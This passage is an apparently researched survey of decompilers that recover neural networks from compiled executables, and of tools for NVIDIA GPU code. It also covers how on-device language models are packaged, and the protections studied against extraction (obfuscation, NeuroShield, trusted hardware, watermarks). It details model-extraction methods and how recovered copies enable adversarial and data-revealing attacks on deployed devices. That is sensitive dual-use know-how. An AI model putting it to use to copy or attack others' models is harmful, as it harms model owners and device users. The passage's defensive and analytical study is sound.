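Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 stripped executables made from 12 networks. Of these, 54 covered six networks and nine compiler configurations from BTD's tests. Another 24 were compiled with TVM 0.17, then the latest version, a further ten were for AArch64 processors, and the remaining eight were quantised.

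Across the unquantised programs, NeuroDeX named 99.22% of operators correctly for TVM and 97.62% for Glow. Its worst result was 86.36%, on VGG16 compiled by the oldest Glow version. It did about as well on TVM 0.17 as on the older versions, although it had no training on any of them. This is the clearest advantage of a general-purpose language model, since BTD needs a separate classifier for each compiler version.

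Li and colleagues report that after they fixed the errors, every recovered model gave the right outputs, apart from the small differences in Inceptionv1 discussed earlier. The fixing was only partly automatic. NeuroDeX can match known patterns to repair operators that the compiler split across several functions, and it can locate a wrong activation function by comparing the rebuilt network's intermediate values with those in the running program. But half of the naming errors followed no pattern, and a person had to find those by checking the decompiled code after the rebuilt model crashed.

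NeuroDeX was also faster than BTD on every program that Li and colleagues timed. The table shows the time in seconds, with BTD first and NeuroDeX second:

| Network | TVM, unoptimised | TVM, optimised | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 676; 77 | 265; 122 | 2,905; 205 |
| ResNet18 | 469; 41 | 681; 128 | 2,416; 129 |
| Inceptionv1 | 983; 208 | 706; 289 | 4,329; 305 |
| ShuffleNetv2 | 153; 66 | 93; 81 | 296; 75 |

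On average, BTD took 6.79 times as long as NeuroDeX on unoptimised TVM programs, 2.77 times as long on optimised ones and 12.76 times as long on Glow programs. The difference was largest for Glow, whose long recordings BTD has to shorten and execute symbolically. For ShuffleNetv2 compiled by TVM with optimisation, the two tools took nearly the same time. The times cover only naming operators and recovering attributes, and Li and colleagues did not time VGG16, the largest network. An analyst with a single executable might not care whether the work takes five minutes or an hour, so NeuroDeX's much lower memory and processing needs matter more than its speed.

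### Quantised models

A quantised network stores each weight as an integer and multiplies it by a scale to approximate the original number. With a scale of 0.02, for example, the integer 35 represents 0.7. A decompiler can copy the integers exactly, but it also needs the scales to rebuild an ordinary floating-point model.

In TVM's programs, part of this scaling appears as a multiplication by a large integer followed by a shift, which discards binary digits. In an example from Li and colleagues, the program multiplies by 1,868,940,544 (hexadecimal `6f65c500`) and discards 40 (hexadecimal `28`) binary digits, which is the same as multiplying by about 0.0017. NeuroDeX extracts this factor from the decompiled code and applies it to the weights.

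The next step depends on how TVM quantised the model. In "global scale" mode, every operator has the same scale, and the adjusted weights are already close to the originals. In the other mode, TVM uses sample data to choose a scale for each operator, minimising a measure of difference called the KL divergence. After optimisation, NeuroDeX can't reliably tell these scales apart from ordinary multiplications, so each layer's weights are off by an unknown factor. To estimate these factors, NeuroDeX runs the executable on a set of images, records the labels, and trains the rebuilt model to give similar answers, adjusting only the factors.

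Li and colleagues tried both modes on four networks. On average, the recovered model's first choice of label matched the executable's on 72% of inputs, but the results varied widely:

| Quantisation mode | Lowest top-1 agreement | Lowest top-5 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Global scale | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| KL divergence | 73.0% | 96.4% |

Top-5 agreement is more lenient, since it uses the recovered model's five most likely labels. The two ResNets did well in both modes. MnasNet and MobileNetv2 did worse. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' smaller size, which makes them more sensitive to scale errors, and partly to the global scale mode, which tends to blur the boundaries between classes.

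The KL divergence results required training images, which decompilation normally does not. Li and colleagues used 5,000, far too few to train such a network from scratch. When they took a randomly initialised network with the correct computation graph and trained all its weights on the same images, top-1 agreement never exceeded 0.6%. NeuroDeX had therefore recovered a great deal from the executable. Still, a model that disagrees with the original on a quarter of inputs, or three-quarters in the worst case, is only an approximate copy. It might be good enough for preparing an attack, but not for replacing the original in a product.

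### The dispute over BTD's accuracy

Li and colleagues also re-examined BTD's operator classifier. They found that 57.9% of its training data for TVM and 18.3% for Glow also appeared in the test data, even though the training and test networks were different. This can happen because different networks often contain the same operator with the same dimensions, and a compiler can turn these into identical code.

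Li and colleagues removed the overlapping examples, retrained the classifier with BTD's default settings and measured its accuracy in two ways. For each function, the classifier makes a yes-or-no prediction about every possible operator. Exact accuracy is the share of functions for which all these predictions are right. Per-label accuracy, which Li and colleagues call "type Hamming accuracy", is the share of individual predictions that are right. If there are 20 possible operators and the classifier mistakes a convolution for a max pooling, its predictions for those two operators are wrong but the other 18 are right. Its per-label accuracy for that function is 90%, even though it misidentified the function.

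The retrained classifier scored very differently on the two measures:

| Compiler version | Exact accuracy | Per-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TVM 0.7, unoptimised | 80.40% | 96.42% |
| TVM 0.8, unoptimised | 64.43% | 94.57% |
| TVM 0.9 (development), unoptimised | 61.31% | 98.50% |
| TVM 0.7, optimised | 70.33% | 98.04% |
| TVM 0.8, optimised | 57.67% | 97.05% |
| TVM 0.9 (development), optimised | 54.86% | 97.10% |
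| Glow 2020 | 72.57% | 97.33% |
| Glow 2021 | 79.36% | 98.48% |
| Glow 2022 | 78.99% | 96.91% |

Exact accuracy is the better measure for a decompiler, because one wrong operator can ruin the rebuilt model. Some results are also far below the averages. On the newest optimised TVM version, the classifier correctly named only 2.94% of MobileNetv2's operators, compared with 79.22% of Inceptionv1's. The unweighted average of the six networks for that version is about 45%, but Li and colleagues report 54.86% without explaining how they weighted the figures.

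It is unclear which measure BTD's original results used. BTD's developers describe a prediction as correct only if it names exactly the same operation, which suggests exact accuracy. But they report 99.69% for one optimised version of ResNet18. Li and colleagues' percentages imply that this network has 33 operator functions. One mistake would therefore lower exact accuracy to about 97%, so the published figure must be an average over several runs, or include other functions or individual labels in the count.

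BTD's original test still has some value despite the overlap, because a real analyst will also meet common operators that the classifier has seen before, and may benefit from that. But the test could not measure how well the classifier handles unfamiliar operators, which the retrained version handles badly. The new figures measure the classifier alone, and Li and colleagues do not report how many of its errors BTD's correction rules would have caught.

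The rest of BTD made no errors once Li and colleagues had corrected the operator names. This is better than the result BTD's developers reported, since they could not recover one layer of the optimised ResNet18 without consulting the original model. Li and colleagues do not discuss the difference. BTD's developers do not appear to have published a reply to the criticism.

Other researchers still treat BTD as the standard tool. In *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it as their representative decompiler when testing a new way to protect compiled models.

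### Newer decompilers and language models

Another decompiler, REDLC, works on programs compiled by TVM. According to the review *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (2026), it recovers the computation graph, infers operator types and attributes from disassembled code, and produces a model that an attacker can retrain. A second 2026 review, by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, adds that REDLC combines three kinds of neural network, outputs Keras models, and recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy.

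The review does not specify whether the 99% refers to operators, attributes or the recovered models' predictions, so the figure can't be compared with NeuroDeX's. REDLC, like BTD's classifier, learns from examples of compiled code, so its training and test data may also overlap.

The language models in NeuroDeX's tests date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than the best models now available. Besides GPT-4o, Li and colleagues tried four others on three networks:

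| Language model | TVM, unoptimised | TVM, optimised | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 97.06–100% | 97.67–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 93.94–100% | 96.12–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.57–100% | 97.47–100% | 81.40–100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.87–100% | 81.01–94.12% | 31.43–36.89% |

NeuroDeX performs similarly with the stronger language models, but GPT-4o mini named only about a third of Glow's operators correctly. Li and colleagues' conclusion that NeuroDeX is not sensitive to the choice of language model therefore holds only for the stronger ones. GPT-4o mini did well on unoptimised TVM programs, where the tensor shapes had already ruled out most of the candidates. So NeuroDeX's high accuracy on TVM is partly due to the information in TVM's checks, and a compiler that left them out would make the language model's task harder.

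Nobody appears to have published results for NeuroDeX with a newer language model. A better model could hardly improve the naming of operators on these test programs, since GPT-4.1 was already close to 100% accurate. It could help more with the errors that Li and colleagues had to fix by hand. A language model working as an agent with access to tools could inspect the code after a crash, change the operator and run the comparison again.

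Researchers have already built such agents for ordinary reverse engineering. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) describes systems that analyse the output of conventional decompilers, including one that unpacks Android apps with JADX before passing the code to a language model. The same approach should work for compiled networks, perhaps better than for most software, because an agent could check each recovered operator against numbers recorded from the running program.

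## Language models, graphics processors and accelerators

The published decompilers have mostly recovered image classifiers that run on ordinary processors (CPUs). Large language models usually run on graphics processors, and many phones and circuit boards run neural networks on an accelerator chip, often a neural processing unit (NPU). Graphics processors and accelerators have their own machine code, and language models are often installed in a different form from the executables used to test the decompilers.

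### Why BTD handles only CPUs

Liu and colleagues limited BTD to CPUs partly because tools for other chips were lacking. BTD needs a disassembler and an instrumentation tool, such as Intel Pin, that can record a run. NVIDIA supplied a disassembler for its graphics processors but published only part of the instruction set. Intel's instrumentation tool, GTPin, was immature and worked only on Intel's own graphics hardware. Liu and colleagues thought it would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build such tools without the manufacturers' help.

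They also considered CPU executables harder to reverse engineer than code compiled for graphics processors. For a CPU, TVM produced one stand-alone program. For a graphics processor, it produced a runtime library with detailed information about the model, plus separate code for the chip. An analyst could read much of the network's structure from the library instead of reconstructing it.

This argument depended as much on how the model was packaged as on the processor, because some of TVM's CPU models also came with a readable file of connections, as NNReverse's did. The contrast is weaker still in 2026, because TVM's current virtual machine calls the compiled operators in order on both types of processor, so a CPU program should also contain a list of calls that an analyst can read. Programs for graphics processors from other compilers may also include no readable description of the model.

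### Reading NVIDIA's machine code

NVIDIA's graphics processors execute machine code called SASS. A compiled network becomes a series of SASS functions, called kernels, which a CPU program starts one after another. NVIDIA's documentation names the SASS instructions but barely explains them. *NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026) reports that it doesn't even give the number of general-purpose registers. NVIDIA does document PTX, a higher-level code that its compiler translates into SASS, but developers can leave the PTX out of the programs they ship.

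Wan and colleagues worked out the instructions by combining NVIDIA's PTX manual, hobbyists' notes and experiments. Take this instruction:

```
IMAD R0, R7, R0, R4
```

A similar PTX instruction multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so this instruction probably computes R0 = R7 × R0 + R4. To check, an analyst can pause the program in NVIDIA's debugger, set R7, R0 and R4 to 3, 5 and 2, and run only this instruction. If the guess is right, R0 will hold 17.

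NVLift, the resulting tool, translates SASS into LLVM's intermediate representation, which existing analysis tools can read. It supports 47 instructions, which make up 88.39% of the code in 18 NVIDIA libraries. Wan and colleagues tested it on 11 kernels they had written, including a ReLU, a convolution and a fully connected layer. All 11 translations compiled, but only five gave the right results. The other six tried to access invalid memory addresses. Wan and colleagues also passed the translated ReLU to RetDec, an existing decompiler, and obtained C-like code.

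In *CuLifter*, Zhao, Pu and colleagues (2026) took the same approach much further. They identify data types as the central difficulty. An x86 processor keeps floating-point numbers and integers in separate registers, but an NVIDIA chip keeps both in the same ones. The same 32 bits can represent 4.0 as a floating-point number or 1,082,130,432 as an integer, and the register doesn't show which is meant. CuLifter starts from instructions that reveal a type, such as a floating-point addition, and follows the value through instructions that copy it. If a later instruction treats the same bits as a different type, CuLifter adds an explicit reinterpretation at that point.

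NVLift assumes that compilers do not perform integer arithmetic on floating-point data. Zhao and colleagues found more than 1.5 million type conflicts in their test programs, most of them deliberate optimisations. When they turned off type recovery, the share of open-source test applications that ran correctly fell from 100% to 13.1%, and most of the failures were crashes. Mistaken types might therefore explain some of NVLift's invalid addresses, though neither paper shows this.

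CuLifter translated all 11,977 kernels in its test set, including thousands from NVIDIA's closed-source neural network library, cuDNN. Zhao and colleagues could check only 3,584 of the translations by running them, and 3,452 of those (96.3%) gave the right results. Many of the rest could not be checked because they had no identifiable output or because the original kernel crashed on the made-up inputs.

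### From kernels to models

Other tools for NVIDIA's chips have improved too. Zhao and colleagues list NVBit, which instruments SASS programs as they run, so NVIDIA's hardware now has a counterpart to Intel Pin. *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (2026) provides the first open, machine-readable description of how each instruction's bits divide into fields.

NVIDIA still offers no public assembler for its recent data-centre chips, so an analyst who edits the disassembled text cannot easily turn it back into a program. Gai (2026), in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra*, solves this with F2Asm, a tool that learns the encoding from pairs of disassembled text and original machine code. F2Asm treats every bit of a 128-bit instruction as a combination of bits from the instruction's operands, and uses the pairs to work out the combinations.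 It exactly rebuilt the code of 3,225 programs, about 3.4 billion bytes.

Gai also found that NVIDIA's disassembler sometimes prints the same text for two different instructions. A decompiler that reads only this text could therefore miss a difference between two programs.

These tools recover code but not the model it implements. CuLifter, like an ordinary decompiler, turns a convolution into loops and arithmetic. To recover the model, an analyst would still need the steps that BTD and NeuroDeX perform on CPU code. Much of their method should carry over to graphics processors because it relies on the data passed between functions, but nobody appears to have published a tool that performs these steps on graphics processor code.

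Programs that call library kernels might be easier to reverse engineer. The NNFusion programs in BTD's tests called a ready-made library, so BTD could identify an operator from the library function and read its dimensions and the location of its weights from the arguments. An analyst could treat calls to cuDNN in the same way.

Optimised kernels can be very long. Zhao and colleagues' test set included 63 kernels from FlashAttention, a library that performs a language model's attention step in one fused operation. These kernels averaged about 112,000 instructions each. Recognising such a kernel would be far easier than deriving its formula.

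### Accelerators and the last step of compilation

Accelerators are harder to study, partly because their instruction sets are often secret. NeuroScope avoids the problem by forcing the network to run on the CPU instead. Another option is to look for an earlier form of the model on the device, but this works only if the last step of compilation happens there.

Apple's Core ML framework compiles models into `.mlmodelc` bundles, for which no public decompiler exists. In newer bundles, the network is a program in Apple's Model Intermediate Language (MIL), which the device translates for the CPU or Apple's Neural Engine at run time. The bundle must therefore contain a chip-independent description of the network.

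In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 855 bundles from an iOS test device and Apple's system images, counting copies on different platforms separately. They extracted the MIL text and the weights, adjusted the operator names and number types, and repackaged the result for Apple's public conversion tools. This produced 155 models that loaded and made predictions, or 18% of all the bundles and 93% of the 166 that contained MIL. Most of the other bundles used older formats that the method doesn't cover. Like REOM's work on TFLite, this is conversion rather than decompilation, since the MIL text already names the operators.

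Agyemang and colleagues also found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 files and bundles in their wider collection, so a model that runs on a secret chip may still be easy to copy.

An analyst has much less to work with if developers finish compiling the model before they ship it. *EvoComp* (2026) describes a language model that its developers compiled on a PC into native commands for an NPU. A device needs only these native files, and an analyst would have to know the NPU's instructions to read them.

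### Whether compilers can handle language models

Early evidence on language models was poor because the compilers often failed, and a decompiler cannot be tested fairly on a program that was compiled incorrectly. Liu and colleagues tried to compile the two small recurrent networks mentioned earlier with each of eight compiler versions. Seven of the 16 attempts crashed, and five produced programs with wrong outputs.

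Modern language models are transformers, not recurrent networks. Their central operation is attention, which lets each word draw on information from other words:

```
attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V
```

Q, K and V are arrays that the network computes from the text, and *d* is the length of each row of Q and K. A compiler can break attention down into two matrix multiplications, a division and a softmax, which are all familiar operators. But neither multiplication uses stored weights, because both of its inputs come from earlier operators. A decompiler designed to find a block of weights for every large matrix multiplication would need a different rule. If the compiler instead fuses the whole formula into one operation, as FlashAttention does, the decompiler must be able to recognise that operation.

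The papers on BTD, DnD, NeuroScope and NeuroDeX report no tests on transformers, although NeuroShield, a protection for compiled models, was tested on some. Wu and colleagues say NeuroScope does not support transformer blocks but could if its neural networks were trained on suitable examples.

In 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that they knew of no mature way to compile language models into stand-alone executables for edge devices. They noted that existing software usually stores the weights separately and loads them at run time. They expected NeuroDeX's main components to work on language models, but only after much more development.

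### How language models reach devices

Li and colleagues' statement is still broadly right if "stand-alone" means a single program with the weights inside. It would be wrong to conclude that nobody compiles language models. MLC LLM, an open-source project, uses TVM to compile a model's operators ahead of time, but leaves the weights in separate files. The main deployment formats expose very different amounts of information:

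| Software | What the developer ships | What an analyst can read | What is harder to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | A GGUF model file and a general runtime | Named weights and the model's settings; the runtime's source code is public | Little, unless the file is encrypted |
| ExecuTorch | A `.pte` program file and a runtime | Operator calls and weights | Parts already compiled for an accelerator |
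| MLC LLM | A compiled library and weight files | Names and shapes of the weights | The compiled operators |
| TensorRT | An engine file for NVIDIA's runtime | Inputs and outputs; sometimes details of the layers | The engine's format and the kernels inside it |

Model files are also easy to find. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) lists markers that identify LiteRT (the new name for TensorFlow Lite), ONNX and PyTorch mobile files. An analyst does not need a decompiler for a language model in GGUF. Decompilation is more relevant to MLC LLM's libraries and TensorRT's engines. MLC LLM's weights are separate and named, which would make the work much easier than it is for BTD, which has to find unlabelled weights in memory.

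The NPU model in *EvoComp* comes closest to an exception, and also shows why developers separate the weights. The compiler required fixed input and output sizes, so the developers built four versions of the language model, each with its own copy of the same weights. Four copies of 1.5 gigabytes of weights, for example, would take up 6 gigabytes. The developers used a tool from the chip's vendor to extract the shared weights and avoid this duplication.

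### Networks that choose their own path

BTD and NeuroDeX both assume that a single input runs every part of the network. This is reasonable for most of the networks in their tests, but two common designs break the assumption. Their published tests cover neither design, so the effects of these designs have to be inferred from how the tools work.

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router network selects a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The experts usually have the same shape, so one compiled function can handle them all. Running the model on a single input may therefore execute all the code but read only a fraction of the weights. BTD measures a block of weights by the addresses accessed during a run, so it would miss the unused experts, just as it could miss unused rows of an embedding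 table.

Suppose that each layer has 128 experts and picks 8 for each token. If the choices were random, the chance that 100 tokens would all miss a particular expert is:

```
(1 − 8/128)^100 ≈ 0.0016
```

A model with 48 such layers has 6,144 experts, so about ten would remain unseen. With 200 tokens, the expected number of unseen experts falls to about 0.015. Real routers do not choose experts at random, and an input that repeats one word might keep activating the same ones. The analyst would need varied text, but not a large training set. If the weights are in a separate file, the analyst can read the unused experts directly from it.

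Early exits are a more serious problem because they let a network return an answer partway through if its confidence is high enough. If an analyst records the network classifying an easy picture, the later layers never run, and the recovered model stops at the exit. That shortened model would still pass a recompilation test on other easy pictures. To recover the full network, the analyst has to find an input that continues past the exit or use static analysis to find the functions that didn't run. Either way, the analyst also has to recover the confidence threshold that determines whether the network exits early.

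## What a recovered model is used for and how compiled models can be protected

A DNN executable can do little except run its network. A recovered model is therefore as useful to owners who have lost their original files as it is to attackers, although the papers on decompilers report more detailed measurements of attacks than of repairs.

### Uses for owners and defenders

The clearest demonstrated constructive use of a recovered model is moving it to new hardware. A company might depend on a classifier that was compiled for x86 years ago and whose original model file is lost. Liu and colleagues took models that BTD had recovered from x86 programs and recompiled them for graphics processors. They only had to choose different compiler options, because a model specification contains nothing tied to x86. For a real product, an engineer would still have to rewrite the code around the network,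 such as the steps that resize a photograph and turn a class number into a word.

A buyer may want to inspect a closed model for a backdoor, which makes a network behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign. Wu and colleagues list backdoor detection among the uses of reverse engineering compiled networks. Many detection methods use gradients to search for a small pattern that pushes almost any input into the same class. These methods need the weights, which NeuroScope does not recover, so BTD or NeuroDeX would be more suitable. An approximate copy, like those that NeuroDeX produced from some quantised programs, might not reproduce a backdoor faithfully, so finding none in the copy may be only weak evidence that the original has none.

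Wu and colleagues also list patching as a use of DnD. An engineer could recover a network that keeps misreading one kind of sign, retrain part of it and compile a replacement. If the architecture stays the same, the engineer could instead write the corrected weights over the old ones, in the order the compiler chose, and leave the rest of the firmware unchanged. A patch to an ordinary program often changes a few instructions whose effect a programmer can work out, but new weights can change the network's output for any input. The engineer therefore needs test data to check that the fix hasn't broken something else.

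### What attackers gain

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker with only the executable must try changes and watch the outputs, whereas an attacker with a recovered model can use its gradients to find directly which changes matter. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on ResNet18, compiled by TVM with full optimisation. In 20 minutes, the attack on the recovered model produced 34,780 adversarial examples, about 153 times as many as the 228 produced by the attack on the executable.

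Part of this difference may have nothing to do with decompilation. The recovered model ran in PyTorch on a graphics processor, while the executable was built for an x86 processor, so each attempt on the executable probably took longer. Liu and colleagues also do not mention whether they used the repaired or the damaged copy of the network, which is the version of ResNet18 that BTD could not fully recover without the original model. A slightly damaged copy might still have been good enough, since adversarial examples prepared on one network often fool a similar one.

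Liu and colleagues also used the recovered model to synthesise images typical of the classes it had learned. The same attempt on the executable produced only random noise. Earlier researchers had used such images to train a new network, but an attacker with a decompiled model already has a working copy, so the images matter more for what they reveal about private training data.

The small ResNet on NXP's microcontroller board normally classified 88.4% of images correctly. According to Wu and colleagues, a black-box attack reduced this to 57.3%, while a white-box attack using the model recovered by DnD reduced it to 11.4%. Random guessing among the ten classes would score 10%.

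NeuroScope recovers no weights, so it supports only a grey-box attack. The attacker trains a public network of the same architecture to imitate the target, then prepares adversarial examples on the imitation. Wu and colleagues tried this on the closed-source classifier from NXP's i.MX 8M Plus board, which classified 74.4% of 1,000 unaltered images correctly. For the grey-box attack they started from MobileNet v2, the architecture they believed they had recovered, and for the black-box attack from ResNet-50. They trained both imitations on the same images and recorded outputs. The target's accuracy fell as they allowed larger changes to the images:

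| Attack | Changes up to 0.01 | Changes up to 0.1 | Changes up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, using ResNet-50 | 63.8% | 49.9% | 35.6% |
| Grey-box, using MobileNet v2 | 61.2% | 37.6% | 23.0% |

Knowing the architecture made little difference for the smallest changes, which are the hardest to notice. The size of the gain also depends on which architecture the black-box attacker guesses. MobileNet v2 is a popular network for small devices, so an attacker without NeuroScope might well have tried it first and done equally well.

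### What the comparisons assume about access

In all three comparisons, the stronger attacker has the program or can watch it run, while the weaker one can only send it inputs. The DnD test needed a debugger only to copy the program off the board. NeuroScope needs a debugger while the network runs, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if the manufacturer has removed the debugging ports and disabled the equivalent software feature. They suggest workarounds, such as running the firmware in an emulator, but did not use them in their tests.

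However, an attacker may need access to only one device, because manufacturers often install the same model in every unit of a product. The attacker could buy one unit, recover its model and prepare adversarial examples for all the others. The attacker would then only need to get the altered inputs to the victim's device. That is easy if the device accepts uploaded pictures and much harder if it takes its input from a camera, because lighting and viewing angle change what the network receives.

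An attacker with full control of the victim's device has simpler options than decompiling the model, such as replacing it or changing its answers directly. Decompilation is therefore most useful for fooling a network when the attacker controls one copy and the victim uses another.

### Why ordinary obfuscation works badly

Developers who cannot stop people from copying a program can obfuscate it to make it harder to analyse. Zhong and colleagues tested whether four general-purpose obfuscators (Fusor, OLLVM, Tigress and Loki) could protect networks compiled by TVM. The networks were three image classifiers, the text classifier FastText and two transformers (the language model ALBERT and the protein sequence model ESM). They then tried to recover the operators with DnD and an extended version of BTD. They counted an operator as recovered if the tool got both its type and its attributes right.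 They did not test whether the tools could recover weights.

The table includes NeuroShield, which Zhong and colleagues designed themselves. They tried DnD only on the image classifiers. The last column shows how many times as long the protected program took to run as the unprotected one.

| Protection | DnD, image models | Extended BTD, image models | Extended BTD, text and protein models | Running time |
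|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Fusor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00–1.13 |
| OLLVM | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1.83–7.13 |
| Tigress | 0% | 100% | 94.83% | 194–633 |
| Loki | 0% | 100% (one model) | 100% (one model) | About 1,700–3,700 |
| NeuroShield | 0% | 3.03% | 47.18% | 1.08–1.36 |

The first row is useful evidence in itself, because it shows that BTD's approach can handle small transformers.

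Zhong and colleagues report that their attack recovered 98.5% of operators despite general obfuscation. This figure combines results for all four obfuscators, where the extended BTD succeeded on 1,624 of 1,648 functions. All 24 failures were in transformers protected by Tigress, where the record of executed instructions exceeded a one-terabyte limit. Only ten of the functions came from programs protected by Loki, because four of its six programs ran out of memory and never finished.

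DnD recovered nothing from programs protected by OLLVM, Tigress or Loki, so the 98.5% does not apply to it. General obfuscation can therefore stop an analyst who has a copy of some firmware but no way to run it. It also slows down an analyst who can run the program. With Tigress, the extended BTD needed almost a week for the image models instead of 38 minutes. But obfuscation can make a network run hundreds of times more slowly, which would be too slow for most products.

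One standard technique, mixed Boolean-arithmetic, replaces simple arithmetic with an equivalent mixture of arithmetic and operations on individual bits. For example:

```
x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2·(x ∧ y)
```

Here ⊕ keeps the bits in which two numbers differ, and ∧ keeps the bits set in both. For 5 and 3 (101 and 011 in binary), the right-hand side is 6 + 2·1, or 8. The formula works because each bit of an integer stands for a fixed power of two. Floating-point numbers use some of their bits for an exponent, so the formula fails on them. Applying it to the bit patterns of 1.0 and 1.0 gives the pattern for about 1.7 × 10³⁸ instead of 2.

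All six test networks compute in floating point, so an obfuscator could disguise only the integer arithmetic that calculates memory addresses. A tool that runs the program can record the final addresses without analysing that arithmetic. Disguising integer arithmetic should work better on quantised networks, which compute mostly with integers. The method that Hu and colleagues published in 2026 is meant to extend the technique to floating-point code.

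Another technique adds false branches. The obfuscator inserts a condition that looks uncertain but always has the same result, then puts meaningless code in the branch that never runs. In an ordinary program, an analyst might mistake this for code that handles a rare event, such as a full disk. But in a compiled network, a single random input runs practically all the genuine code, so an analyst can ignore whatever doesn't run. The false conditions available for floating-point code are also easy to spot because they test whether two numbers are exactly equal, which rounding makes very unlikely.

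OLLVM, Tigress and Loki also cut the code into small pieces and add a dispatcher that decides which piece runs next. This hides the loops that DnD relies on. The extended BTD records the pieces in the order they run, and its taint analysis discards the dispatcher's instructions because they contribute nothing to the output.

### How NeuroShield protects a network

Zhong and colleagues built NeuroShield into TVM, so a developer applies it while compiling the original model. It changes the code properties that make networks easy to decompile.

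**Flexible operator fusion** puts several major operators into one function. TVM normally merges a convolution with the ReLU that follows it, but NeuroShield can add the next convolution too. This reduced the three image models from 82 functions to 33. A tool built to handle at most one convolution per function then has to analyze a much more complicated formula.

**Fake operator insertion** adds branches that depend on the network's input. NeuroShield runs the training data through the model and records the range of one value in each operator's output. If this value stays between 1.5 and 2.5 for the training data, for example, the compiled program runs the real next operator, such as a ReLU, only when the value is in that range. It runs a fake addition below 1.5 and a fake convolution above 2.5. A meaningless test input is likely to produce a value outside the range and lead the analyst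 to the wrong operator. With two fakes for each of three real operators, a function has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible paths.

**Operator computation reordering** changes the order of an operator's loops. Normally a convolution finishes one output number before it starts the next, so an analyst needs to record only a small part of the computation. After reordering, the program adds a partial result to each output in turn and finishes them all near the end.

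The extended BTD recovered one of the 33 functions in the protected image models and 201 of the 426 in the text and protein models. Fusion alone had reduced the number of functions recovered to 4 and 265, respectively. Reordering did not reduce the number of operators the tool recovered, but it made the analysis of the unfused programs take about three or four times as long.

NeuroShield protected the text and protein models less well because their graphs branch and rejoin often, and it does not fuse an operator into the next one if the operator's output goes to more than one place. Recovering half the operators does not give an analyst a working network, but the analyst might be able to guess the rest because transformers repeat the same block many times and their designs are often public. NeuroShield also leaves the weights unchanged. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether someone could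 combine a guessed architecture with these weights.

### What NeuroShield costs and which attacks it has faced

NeuroShield increases running time by 7.8% to 36.1%, which is modest compared with most of the general obfuscators. However, the figure for ALBERT excludes reordering, which would have made that model take about 2.5 times as long to run. The program file, excluding the weights, grew by 9% to 202%.

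A genuine input can fall outside the recorded range, and the network then runs a fake operator and may give a wrong answer, which ordinary obfuscation should never cause. In ESM's test data, 4% of inputs fell outside the range, lowering its accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%. The other five models lost less than half a percentage point. Zhong and colleagues recommend widening the range by half its width on each side, so that 1.5 to 2.5 would become 1.0 to 3.0. A wider range would also let more of an analyst's made-up inputs through, and they did not measure how much this would weaken the protection.

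Besides DnD and the extended BTD, Zhong and colleagues used angr to search for inputs that reach each path. They ran it on four of the six models, allowing five days for each. Angr worked out every path in 82 of the 87 functions protected by Fusor, but in only one of the 34 protected by NeuroShield.

Zhong and colleagues did not test NeuroShield against NeuroScope or NeuroDeX, and their tests with BTD used random inputs. Realistic inputs would normally lead to the real operators. They argue that attackers rarely know what valid inputs look like, because users often prepare the data before sending it to the model. This argument is reasonable for a model on a server but weaker for a phone app, which contains both the model and the code that prepares its inputs, and whose purpose is usually obvious. Fusion would still hinder someone analysing the app. The results for fusion without the fake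 operators, 4 of 33 functions and 265 of 426, are probably the best available guide to what the extended BTD could recover with realistic inputs.

### Trusted hardware and watermarks

Obfuscation is meant to make a program hard to understand, but the code can still be read. A trusted execution environment prevents reading by running code in an area of memory that the device's main operating system cannot inspect. If the stored copy of the model is also encrypted, a decompiler has no readable code to analyze.

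Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ASGARD*, use virtualisation, which lets one device run several isolated systems, to protect models from the device's owner. They explain that some earlier designs kept the whole network in a protected area, which meant using only the CPU or making substantial changes to manufacturers' closed-source software. Others moved part of the network outside, which either exposed that part or slowed the model down considerably.

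Large language models make these problems worse. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a conflict between speed and memory, since keeping the weights ready in protected memory takes up space the phone needs for other things. Their design also has to share the accelerator chip safely between protected and ordinary programs. In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider protecting only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on private data. Moving data in and out of the protected area still causes too much delay, so they protect only the most sensitive adapters.

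A watermark is a concealed pattern in a model that helps the owner prove later that a copy is stolen, but it does not hide the model. Developers usually add one during training, but many app developers lack the expertise, and an app store cannot retrain a model that can only be run. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a writable version of the model and calculates the watermark's values without training. The tool succeeded on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81.14%).

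THEMIS uses reverse engineering defensively, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse the ability to make models writable. The simplest way to watermark a DNN executable would be to add the watermark before compiling. An exact decompiler would then copy the watermark along with the weights, although Zhong and colleagues note that rearranging a network's structure can remove watermarks without changing what the network computes.

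### Bit flips in compiled code

Compilation also creates a weakness unrelated to copying. In many memory chips, a program that rapidly accesses one row of memory can change bits in neighbouring rows, even rows that belong to another program. Earlier attacks used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to corrupt the weights of networks running in frameworks such as PyTorch. They typically required changing more than a dozen bits and knowing all the weights.

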